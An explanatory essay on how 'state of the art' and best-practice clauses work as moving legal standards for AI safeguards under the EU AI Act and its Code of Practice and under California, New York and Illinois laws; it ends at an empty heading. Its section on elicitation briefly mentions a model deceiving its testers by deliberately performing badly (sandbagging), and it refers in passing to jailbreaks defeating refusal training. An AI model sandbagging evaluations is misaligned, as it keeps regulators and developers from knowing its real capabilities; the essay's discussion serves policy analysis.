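# "State of the art" and best-practice clauses as moving standards for AI safeguards

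## What a moving standard is and why AI law uses one

A moving standard is a legal duty whose content depends on current practice or knowledge. When a law uses a phrase such as "state of the art" or "industry best practice", its requirements change as practice and knowledge change, without anyone having to amend the text. Laws on nuclear power, pollution control and product safety have long used such phrases. In AI law, the main example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), a voluntary document whose Safety and Security chapter tells developers of the most capable models how they can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Those duties are largely about safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filtering its answers or protecting its weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need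 to run a copy).

### Three ways to require a safeguard

A legislator who wants a safeguard can write a fixed rule, which specifies the safeguard itself. An outcome target specifies a result, usually a quantitative one, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A moving standard ties the requirement to the best current knowledge or practice in the field, without specifying a particular safeguard or result.

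The literature on regulation more often works with two categories. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how specific the law on advanced AI should be, contrasts rules with principles. A speed limit is a rule, because policymakers settle its content when they draft it and drivers know in advance what the law allows. Rules can be very detailed. The US government's manual on laboratory biosafety even specifies where to put the sinks for handwashing. Under a principle, firms work out what the law requires when they act, and the regulator, who has much more discretion, checks whether their conduct complies. A moving standard resembles a principle in that its content stays open until someone has to comply. But it has an outside reference point, which a bare duty to "take adequate care" lacks. A firm that thinks its own safeguards are adequate can still fall short if other firms or researchers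 have shown something better.

Suppose a developer has a duty to stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon. In year one, the best known method is refusal training, which means fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen examples) to decline dangerous requests. By year three, researchers have shown that users can get round refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and that combining refusal training with two other measures works much better: removing dangerous material from the training data, and running a separate filter over questions and answers. The timetable and the wording of the duties below are invented, but all of these methods appear among the example safeguards in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

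| Form of duty | Sample wording | Demand in year one | Demand in year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | "Train the model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons" | Refusal training | Refusal training |
| Outcome target | "On a weapons-planning test, novices with the model may score at most 5 percentage points above novices with a web search" | Any measures that reach the figure; if none do, no release | The same figure, now for a more capable model |
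| Moving standard | "Apply state-of-the-art safeguards against biological misuse" | Refusal training | Refusal training, data filtering and a separate filter |

The fixed rule becomes the least effective over time. In year three, a developer can fully comply with it while knowing that any determined user can defeat the safeguard, and only amending the rule will change that.

The outcome target holds up better, because a more capable model has to meet the same figure and will probably need the new methods to do so. But it gives developers no reason to go further. If the new methods would cut the gap from five points to one at little cost, a developer already meeting a five-point target would not have to use them. The target would also become outdated, much as the named measure did, if the real danger shifted to a kind of help that the test does not cover.

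The moving standard is attractive because it requires the developer to adopt the better methods without any action by the legislator. However, the developer has to work out when the new methods became the state of the art, which could be when they were published, when an independent team reproduced the result, or when a competitor started using them. The standard also depends on what is known about safeguards rather than on the size of the danger. If the best safeguard in the world fails half the time in year one, a developer who applies it has complied even though the model is still dangerous. The outcome target would have kept that model off the market.

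Actual laws mix these forms, and the Code uses all three. A fixed rule requires signatories to give the regulator their safety policy within five business days of confirming it. An outcome test allows them to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, although each developer writes its own criteria for this. A moving standard requires them to use methods that are at least state of the art for several of the steps in between.

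### The AI Act, the Code and the AI Office

The AI Act places its strictest model-level duties on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. Broadly, it carries systemic risk when its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and it could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computing effort.

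Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The evaluation duty combines two of the forms above. The requirement to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, is a fixed rule, but how well providers must test it is a moving standard, because their protocols and tools must be ones "reflecting the state of the art". The article sets no such standard for mitigating risks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), called the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out its requirements, and gave the duty to "assess and mitigate" as its example.

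The Code is meant to fill that gap. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting over three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants, according to the European Commission. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the work on the safety chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The Commission says the Code creates no obligations of its own. Its legal effect comes from Article 55(2), which lets providers rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Providers who stay outside the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity",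 which slightly overstates it, because the article grants that presumption only to firms that follow a harmonised standard. Signing still makes compliance simpler, because the Commission then focuses on whether the firm keeps to the Code.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had announced by July 2025 that it would not sign. A firm in Meta's position avoids most of the Code's references to the state of the art, at least formally, but the reference in Article 55 of the AI Act still applies to it. CSET also expected the Code to indicate how much rigour the Commission would look for in any alternative way of complying.

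The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises compliance with these duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Office offered to help signatories comply fully and promised not to hold early gaps against them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it can now demand technical documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later in August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

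A safety framework is a company's written policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it applies at each level of risk. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Safety Framework. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats these names as interchangeable, and the Code's own term is "Safety and Security Framework". Signatories must have one, and the framework itself must be state of the art. They choose the level of risk they will accept, but CSET points out that they have to commit to it in advance, which makes it harder to loosen the criteria just before a release. CSET also reported that, when the Code appeared, outside assessments had found acceptable-risk thresholds undefined at almost every leading company. The state-of-the-art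 requirement gives the regulator grounds to criticise a policy that the company wrote for itself.

### Two meanings of "state of the art"

Machine-learning researchers call a model "state of the art" when it has the best score so far on a benchmark, a shared set of test tasks. In that sense the phrase describes capability, which can be ranked by score. The Code uses the phrase for methods of understanding and controlling risk, which have no such ranking. Deciding whether one company's way of estimating biological risk is ahead of another's takes judgement, and experts may well disagree.

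The AI Act uses "state of the art" in both ways. In Article 51, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER V*, the phrase refers to how powerful models have become. The article instructs the Commission to adjust the computing threshold when necessary so that it will "reflect the state of the art". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise describes the most advanced models as "pushing the state of the art", and gives this as a reason to expect new risks from them. In Article 55, the phrase refers to the quality of the testing.

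A company can therefore lead the world in capability and still fall short on safeguards. Progress in capability affects which firms the duties cover and how much harm their models could do, but what those firms must do to prevent that harm depends on progress in safeguards. Nothing in the law makes the two advance at the same rate. If capabilities improve quickly but safety research moves slowly, the legal standard will also rise slowly.

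### Why legislators choose the moving form, and what it costs

The usual reason for using a moving standard is that AI changes faster than legal texts can be revised. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that detailed mandates in a young technology risk "freezing early assumptions into law". The AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold is an example. In a statement published with the safety chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that the figure may have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, but they cited estimates that hundreds would do so within a few years. Revising a text takes time even when everyone agrees it is needed. The Code took about a year from launch to publication, and the Commission has promised to review it at least every two years. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*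 (2026) calls phrases such as "state of the art" and "best practices" dynamic references, and explains that they let expectations develop without continual formal revision.

Legislators also know less than the firms they regulate. The chairs praised the AI Office's staff but complained that following frontier AI developments was "nobody's job" there, and backed a call to enlarge its safety unit to 100 people. An office in that position would struggle to write a good list of compulsory safeguards, but by referring to the state of the art it can rely on knowledge it does not have itself.

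It is less clear that a moving standard solves the problem. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) concludes that open-ended standards may on balance be preferable to prescriptive ones for AI, but that they work only if policymakers keep their knowledge of the systems they govern up to date. A regulator who could not have named the best safeguards in advance will also find it hard to judge, two years later, whether a company is using them. A moving standard seems to postpone the need for expertise from drafting to enforcement, which is useful mainly if the regulator hires experts in the meantime.

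The obvious drawback of a moving standard is uncertainty. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, the working paper behind The Future Society's summary, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) observe that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to decide which measures qualify as state of the art, how to settle competing claims, or when new evidence should change what the regulator expects. The year-three developer in the example above faces this uncertainty, and so does the regulator, who may have to prove that a method was already the state of the art on the day a firm failed to use it.

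Vague duties can also lead firms to set up procedures that courts accept as evidence of diligence, even where the underlying practice stays the same. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) takes this finding from legal scholarship on other fields. An AI company might respond to a state-of-the-art clause by lengthening its safety framework and adding another review committee, while leaving its filter against biological misuse unchanged.

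The Code defines best practice by what providers of systemic-risk models accept among themselves, so the firms under the duty also help decide what it requires. The chairs say they drafted the safety chapter "assuming only about 5-15 providers" would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, and they urged the Commission to keep the scope that narrow, for instance by raising the computing threshold or making it easier for providers to contest the presumption. Regulators can closely supervise so few firms, and heavy demands are easier to justify when they fall only on the companies with the most advanced models. But with only five providers, the views of one or two could strongly influence what counts as best practice. A threshold that let in hundreds of providers would also change the benchmark, since many of the newcomers would presumably have less money and fewer safety researchers than the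 companies the drafters had in mind.

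## What the EU Code of Practice requires, clause by clause

The Code's safety chapter contains ten commitments. The measures under each commitment describe what signatories will do, the appendices add technical detail, and the recitals set out principles for interpreting the rest. The moving standard depends on three terms that are defined in the glossary and used in the measures without further explanation.

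The European Commission's published text defines best practice as the methods accepted among providers of systemic-risk models as best for assessing and mitigating systemic risk "at any given point in time". It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A measure is "appropriate" when it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. It may draw on best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond it.

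Best practice and the state of the art are therefore levels, with an unnamed level of newer methods above them. A method from any of these levels can be "appropriate" if it suits its purpose. The word sets an upper limit, since a provider can argue that an elaborate safeguard is not "necessary" where a simple one is enough. It is less clear whether the word also sets a lower limit. The definition lists nothing below best practice, so a strict reader would conclude that anything worse is never appropriate, while a lenient reader would treat the listed levels as examples.

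Under this definition, best practice depends on what providers believe works best, which may differ from what they do. If five firms all rely on refusal training but agree that adding a separate filter works better, adding the filter is arguably best practice. Refusal training alone is only custom, meaning what firms in the industry do. A method could be state of the art without the firms' approval, even if only a university laboratory has tried it. The definition of state of the art mentions governance, so it also covers ways of running a company, such as who has the power to stop a release.

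### Where each standard applies

The Code calls safeguards "mitigations". Safety mitigations change what a model will do or who can use it, and security mitigations protect the weights from theft.

| Clause | What the provider does | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment 1, Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | Writes its safety framework and keeps it up to date | At least state of the art |
| Measure 3.2 | Tests the model's capabilities and tendencies | At least state of the art |
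| Measure 3.3 | Works out the paths by which the model could lead to harm | At least state-of-the-art methods |
| Measure 3.4 | Estimates how probable and how severe the harm is | At least state-of-the-art methods |
| Appendix 3.2 | Draws out everything the model can do during tests (elicitation) | At least state of the art |
| Appendix 3.3 | Tests whether its safety mitigations work | At least state-of-the-art techniques |
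| Measure 3.5 | Monitors the model after release | Appropriate |
| Measure 5.1 | Applies safety mitigations | Appropriate, and sufficiently robust against attack |
| Measures 6.1 and 6.2, Appendix 4 | Protects the weights | Appropriate to a stated goal, with a list of objectives |

Apart from the framework, the clauses with stricter wording all concern assessing how dangerous a model is, while those on making it less dangerous are worded more loosely. This roughly follows the split in Article 55 of the AI Act.

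The stricter wording applies to the full assessment that providers carry out before release and repeat when circumstances change. During development, they may use lighter checks, such as automated tests. Some requirements do not apply to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

Elicitation must meet a second standard as well as the moving one. It means giving the model tools, extra computing time or further training so that a test does not understate the danger. Under Appendix 3.2, providers must at least match what the likely misusers could get out of the model. A provider whose testing is as good as any in the industry would still fall short if a criminal group could do better. Providers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately performing badly (sandbagging).

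Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Under the glossary, whatever follows "including" is a required minimum, so a filter that users can easily jailbreak is not appropriate, however many competitors use the same one. But Measure 5.1 does not expressly require a provider to match a better safeguard that exists elsewhere. A filter robust enough to bring the risk within the provider's limits seems to comply, even if a rival's filter lets through a tenth as many attacks.

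The Code requires each provider to set a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. Appendix 4 lists security objectives and pairs each with a default measure. For example, the default measure for preventing unauthorised access to weights in storage and transit is encryption with at least 256-bit security. A provider may replace a default measure with another that achieves the same objective. The goal must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the provider's models, so the duty grows with what the models can do, but it has no direct link to advances in security research.

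The clauses also depend on one another. When a provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it must allow a safety margin for users getting round the safeguards, and it must test those safeguards with at least state-of-the-art techniques. The provider must therefore test even an ordinary filter rigorously, but it decides what result is good enough.

### How far recital (a) closes the gap

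In recital (a), signatories recognise that appropriate mitigation measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

Read literally, the exception would hardly ever help a provider whose model is dangerous, because filters and refusal training make misuse less likely but cannot conclusively rule it out. The AI Office could therefore argue that an appropriate safeguard for any model capable of serious harm is normally a state-of-the-art one. It could add that recital (i) requires the whole chapter to be read in light of its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk.

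A provider could reply that "often" does not mean "always". Recitals in EU legislation guide interpretation but cannot create duties by themselves, and a provider would presumably argue that the same holds for a voluntary code. It could also argue that the exception suits testing better than mitigation. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained a very similar exception in its measure on model evaluations. Under that exception, a provider did not need a more sophisticated test if a simple but rigorous one conclusively ruled out some level of risk. A model that cannot answer basic questions about virology, for example, will not help anyone build a weapon, and an expensive laboratory study would only confirm it. The exception therefore makes sense for tests, but no safeguard gives comparable proof. However, the final recital covers any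 "process, measure, methodology, method, or technique", which is broad enough to include mitigations.

Recital (a) probably shifts the burden of explanation to providers without turning "appropriate" into "state of the art". A provider that puts an older safeguard on a risky model can expect the AI Office to ask why, and it would be a weak justification that competitors do the same.

The duty to have a state-of-the-art framework also narrows the gap. Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe which mitigations the provider would need at each tier of risk. A framework that listed only refusal training for the most dangerous tier would be hard to call state of the art if published research had shown that filters work much better. But the description need only be "high-level", so a provider can promise "monitoring of inputs and outputs" without committing to a filter of any particular quality.

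### What a provider has to document

The Model Report is one of two sets of documents that show how a provider chose its safeguards. Every signatory prepares one before putting a model on the market and sends it to the AI Office. The report describes all the safety mitigations, how they satisfy Measure 5.1, and their limitations. It also compares the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the model at its full capability.

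Measure 10.1 requires providers to keep documentation that the AI Office sees only on request. This includes detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety mitigations, kept for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Providers must also record their key decisions and, if they rely on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative measure to comply with the chapter, their reasons for choosing it. The mention of best practice suggests that the drafters expected it to be enough for compliance in some cases.

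The justifications are the most useful part for a regulator, because they show what a company believed the state of the art to be at a given time. But Measure 10.1 does not require providers to collect them in one place and allows them to be compiled after the request arrives, so a provider could revise its reasoning at that point. The measure also does not expressly require providers to say which better methods they considered and rejected. A company could defend its filter at length without mentioning a stronger one, unless an official knew enough to ask.

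### Choosing a safeguard, step by step

The developer in the earlier example must keep its model from helping someone make a biological weapon. All figures in this example are invented. The developer must assess this risk because biological weapons fall within one of the four categories that every signatory has to cover. It begins with a scenario, such as a person with a biology degree but no laboratory experience asking the model for help with a failing experiment. It then tests a version of the model without safeguards, using the tools and extra training that such a person could obtain. Suppose the results put the model in a tier that the developer's framework treats as unacceptable without mitigation.

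The developer has three candidate safeguards, and its testers attack each with the best jailbreaking techniques they can find.

| Safeguard | Standing in the field | Attacks that succeed | Harmless biology questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training alone | All six providers accept it as the best method | 40 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Refusal training plus a filter on questions and answers | Two providers use it and have published good results | 4 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
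| Refusal training plus a monitor of the model's internal activity | The developer invented it and nobody else has tried it | 3 in 100 | 12 in 100 |

Refusal training alone is best practice here, but it is not sufficiently robust for Measure 5.1, because 40% of attacks succeed against it. The monitor could qualify as a "more innovative" method. However, under recital (f), a safeguard is an advance when it addresses a risk while preserving useful capabilities, and the recital's example is reducing biosecurity risk without unduly reducing biomedical capabilities. The developer chooses the filter because the monitor blocks six times as many harmless questions and stops only one more attack in a hundred.

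The developer then repeats the assessment with the filter in place. If the remaining risk, plus a safety margin, is within the limits in its framework, it can release the model. In its Model Report, it explains how the filter satisfies Measure 5.1 and where the filter fails. For Measure 10.1, it records why it regards the filter as state of the art (two other companies use it, with published results) and why refusal training could not rule out the risk. The developer would be wise to record why it did not choose the monitor as well.

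The same reasoning would not work if the developer planned to publish the model's weights. Anyone running the model on their own computers could remove the filter, and Measure 5.1 requires providers to take their release strategy into account. The developer would have to either keep the weights private or use a safeguard that remains in the weights after release, perhaps removing dangerous material from the training data.

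Now suppose that eight months later a competitor publishes a filter that lets through only one attack in a hundred. The Code does not clearly require the developer to adopt it. Providers must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the risk is acceptable, but the old filter works as well as it did before. The examples in Measure 7.6 include a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods, but not an improvement in mitigations, which the equivalent list in the third draft included. The developer could probably wait for the yearly assessment of its framework, or for the six-monthly report that the Code usually requires for a provider's most capable models. Even then, to require the new filter, the AI Office would have to rely on recital (a) or the duty to keep the framework state of the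 art.

### When every provider adopts the state of the art

Under the glossary's definitions, a method can stop being state of the art because every provider complies by using it. Suppose the accepted way to test for biological risk is a written quiz, and the state of the art is a study in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. Six providers sign the Code and all run the study, as Measure 3.2 requires. After a year they agree that it is the best method available, which makes it best practice by definition. Since the state of the art "goes beyond best practice", the study no longer qualifies, and the providers need a better method.

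If researchers have meanwhile developed a better test, the standard has moved, as the drafters presumably intended. If they have not, no method meets the definition, and even a provider running the best test available would be in breach because the six all kept their commitments.

Nobody is likely to enforce the Code that way. Under the purposive reading in recital (i), the two levels are best treated as the same until something better appears. The problem should also be rare, because the forefront includes research, and a young field nearly always has some published method that providers have not yet accepted. More often, the difficulty will be that several such methods exist, each with a little evidence behind it, and the Code does not specify which one a provider has to match.

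The upper boundary of the state of the art is just as unclear. "Appropriate" measures can include methods that go beyond the state of the art, but it is odd for anything to lie beyond a forefront. The boundary matters mainly to competitors, since the company using a new method complies either way. If a new evaluation method is the state of the art, competitors have to do at least as well, but if it goes beyond the state of the art, they can ignore it.

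The Code also leaves open how many providers must accept a method before it becomes best practice, and how anyone would show that they had. The signatories might reach a shared view in their taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and the European Commission describes as a way to apply the Code coherently. A provider gains little by refusing to accept a good new evaluation method, because the method is still state of the art and the provider has to match it anyway. Refusing to accept a new mitigation could help a provider more, because best practice is the most plausible minimum for mitigations.

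Under Recital (f), the state of the art can also advance without any gain in safety. If a provider demonstrates equal or better results by more efficient means, signatories recognise this as an advance that merits "consideration for wider adoption". This is reasonable, since more efficient safeguards are easier for everyone to adopt. The risk is that a provider wrongly concludes its results are equal. It is difficult to show that a shorter evaluation would have caught everything the longer one caught, and a company under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to believe that it would.

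### The AI Act's own wording

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses "state of the art" more loosely than the Code does. Article 8 requires high-risk AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, to meet a specific set of rules, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 50(2), on marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it, uses the same phrase alongside implementation costs and the limits of technical feasibility. Article 55(1)(a), on evaluating systemic-risk models, omits "generally acknowledged". Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and does not mention the state of the art. Article 56, the legal basis for codes of practice, does not mention it either, and calls for measures proportionate to the risks and for attention to international approaches. The EU amended the Act in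 2026, so the current wording may differ.

"Generally acknowledged" implies that the field already agrees. The standard in Articles 8 and 50 is therefore closer to what the Code calls best practice, although those who agree need not all be providers. German law has long distinguished between standards of this kind.

Article 55 lacks that qualifier and could be read as stricter, but it requires "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. A protocol usually becomes standardised only after people have agreed on it, and a test at the forefront of research will rarely have reached that stage. The Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art and does not mention standardised protocols, so signatories may have committed to more than the Act requires. The glossary's definitions apply only to its own chapter of the Code, and the Act does not define "state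 of the art". A company outside the Code could therefore argue that Article 55 requires only established good testing.

### How the wording changed between drafts

Three drafts preceded the final text, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. Over the later drafts, the definition of the state of the art became more demanding, but fewer duties were attached to it.

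The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explained "state of the art" only for safety frameworks. A framework followed the state of the art if it best reflected the findings of research, technology and experience and used "the best known procedures", taking into account other companies' published frameworks. It did not have to be the most detailed, thorough or conservative. Under this version, there is always a state of the art, because some procedure is always the best known.

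The third draft defined the state of the art generally as the most up-to-date stage of development in methods, as shown by industry consensus, such as industry standards, or by confirmation in AI Office guidance. This definition also indicated how to settle a dispute over what qualified. The Office could also list evaluation methods as insufficient, and those methods would not count as state of the art.

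In the final Code, agreement among providers establishes only best practice, and the state of the art must go further. "State of the art" is therefore a higher standard than it was in March 2025. But a breach is harder to prove, because the final definition omits both ways of establishing what the state of the art is. The AI Office can still publish guidance, and recital (i) requires signatories to read the chapter in line with that guidance, but the glossary no longer gives the Office's view any special role.

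The largest reduction was in the requirements for mitigations. The European Commission's third draft would have committed signatories to "proportionate and state-of-the-art" safety mitigations, though these would not always have had to reduce every risk to the greatest extent. Security mitigations also had to be state of the art and reach at least Security Level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which the draft described as protection against well-resourced attackers below the level of a state. The final security goal covers much the same attackers but doesn't require a RAND level. The chairs referred to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not connect them to particular clauses. The narrower wording of Article 55 may be one reason for the reduction, since providers could have objected that the draft went further than the Act.

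A provider could cite this history in a dispute, since replacing a state-of-the-art duty for mitigations with "appropriate" suggests that the drafters meant something less. The AI Office could answer that recital (a) changed as well. The third draft of the recital referred generally to building on state-of-the-art measures, and the final version added that appropriate measures often require at least the state of the art. On that view, the drafters moved the requirement into the recital and added an exception.

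Other changes affect who shapes the standard and how quickly better methods spread. The third draft required a provider's criteria for acceptable risk to align with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or groups of experts, or with AI Office guidance where it existed. The final measure on those criteria doesn't require this. The third draft also required larger providers to explain in each Model Report why their evaluations were state of the art. The final Code leaves such justifications to the records that the AI Office can request.

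The third draft would also have required signatories to advance the state of the art through exploratory research where this was necessary to deal with the risk, and larger signatories to share evaluation tools and best practices. In the final Code, both ideas appear mainly in the recitals, where signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods. A provider that develops a better test does not have to share it.

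## Best-practice clauses in US state law and voluntary commitments

US state laws on AI mention best practice fairly often, but they rarely require a developer to follow it. How much such a clause binds depends mostly on its verb. Suppose most developers regard a separate filter as the best protection against biological misuse. Under a match clause, every developer must install the filter or something as good. Under a take-into-account clause, a developer must consider the filter but may decide against it. A disclosure clause requires a developer to publish its general approach to best practice, which need not mention the filter. A protection clause imposes no duty but gives a developer that follows best practice a benefit, such as a stronger defence if someone sues.

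All four types appear in state laws enacted since September 2025. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the largest developers directly. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on the same day in September 2026, according to CIO Dive.

| Type of clause | Operative words | Law | Who has the duty or the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
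| Match | Audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | SB 315 | Auditors |
| Take into account | The agency "shall identify and consider" existing standards and best practices | SB 813 | A California state agency |
| Disclose | A framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" incorporating best practices | SB 53 and SB 315, with slightly different words in RAISE | Large developers |
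| Protect | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" | SB 813 | A developer that someone sues over harm |

The match and take-into-account clauses bind auditors and a state agency. Developers only have to disclose.

### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 applies its main duties to "large frontier developers". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes these as developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations in training, ten times the EU threshold, and have gross annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework", the American term for a safety framework. According to the legislative digest on CalMatters' *SB 53* page, the framework must cover, among other things, the developer's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best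 practices".

The clause regulates a developer's description of how it incorporates best practices, and "approaches" is a loose word. A developer might write, "We review other companies' published safeguards every year and adopt those we judge suitable." That describes an approach, even if the developer has never adopted anything. A strict reader could argue that a developer can't describe how it incorporates best practices without incorporating some. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the law's purpose supports the looser reading, since the firm sees SB 53 as a move away from direct mandates on operations and towards transparency and reporting.

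A developer must comply with the framework it writes, according to the digest of the earlier law on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page. A developer that promises a filter in its framework and then leaves it out therefore breaks the law. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the Attorney General enforces the civil penalty, and BillTrack50 puts the maximum at $1 million. So a disclosure clause can turn into a match clause, but only if the developer chooses to write its framework that way, and cautious lawyers will presumably advise it to promise less.

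The version of the RAISE Act that New York first passed was stronger and included a take-into-account clause. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, developers had to update their safety protocols every year to account for changes in industry best practices. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that version also required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

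The amended act contains none of these duties. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the act's framework requirements as copied from SB 53, but the two texts differ. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, so a single vague sentence on best practice that might pass in California could fail in New York. Developers must still review their frameworks yearly, but they need to update them only "as appropriate", and the review clause no longer mentions best practice.

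The New York legislature also used the phrase, finding that major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice" but that not all of them disclosed enough. It then made the practice compulsory for every large developer. This fixed rule raises the standard only once. If the leading companies later adopt something better than a framework, the others don't have to follow. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, including further reporting and publication requirements. It could perhaps make developers list the common safeguards they have decided not to use, but the act gives it no clear power to require the safeguards themselves. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

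Illinois follows California's wording almost exactly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to have a framework from 1 January 2028. It also requires a transparency report with each new model, in which developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices. This clause has no legal force, and it concerns the quality of the report rather than of the safeguards. In a dispute, a developer could even cite it as evidence that the legislature knew how to refer to best practice and chose not to require it.

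In both New York and Illinois, a company that fails to comply with its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company does not face these penalties merely because its safeguards fall behind those of other companies.

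ARI objected that SB 53 "lacks updateability". The legislature acknowledged in the law that it may become outdated, but the remedy it chose is an annual agency report. New York and Illinois also rely on annual reports that may recommend changes. ARI proposed that a federal law instead let agencies start formal standard-setting, identify best practices as they emerge from industry commitments, and hold companies to them. That would be a match clause in which a public body decides what developers must match. The state laws refer to industry consensus, which will change, but no developer's duty to adopt safeguards changes with it.

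### Audit and certification in California's 2026 laws

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, criteria and procedures for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, the agency must consider best practices published by government agencies, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies when it writes the criteria. It must also revise the criteria to reflect "emerging best practices", which makes them a moving standard for auditors' competence.

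The law does not set a moving standard for safeguards. An organization applying to become an independent verification organization (IVO) proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methodologies, and the law does not require it to fail a developer whose safeguards are worse than those of competitors. Developers do not have to hire an IVO.

An earlier version of the bill would have made certification far more valuable to developers. According to the digests on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and these bodies could have withdrawn a certificate if a model no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to keep up with their certifier's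 requirements as they changed, but an equally strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

In the final law, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 counts only as evidence, "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the AI caused harm. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability. A developer can present a good audit in court, the claimant can dispute its relevance, and the judge or jury will decide how much weight to give it.

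AB 1405 has even less to do with best practice. By 2029 the same agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. CalMatters' digest of the law lists duties of independence, objectivity and integrity, and a signed statement that the audit followed the law, but no benchmark for the developer's safeguards.

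Illinois also has a protection clause, but it depends on compliance with federal rules. A state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent rules on incident reporting and audits, and a developer that meets those rules is treated as complying with the Illinois act to the same extent. Under SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could satisfy one provision by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the legal basis for the Code. This would bring the EU's references to the state of the art into Illinois law for developers that choose this option.

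### The Seoul commitments and the White House accord

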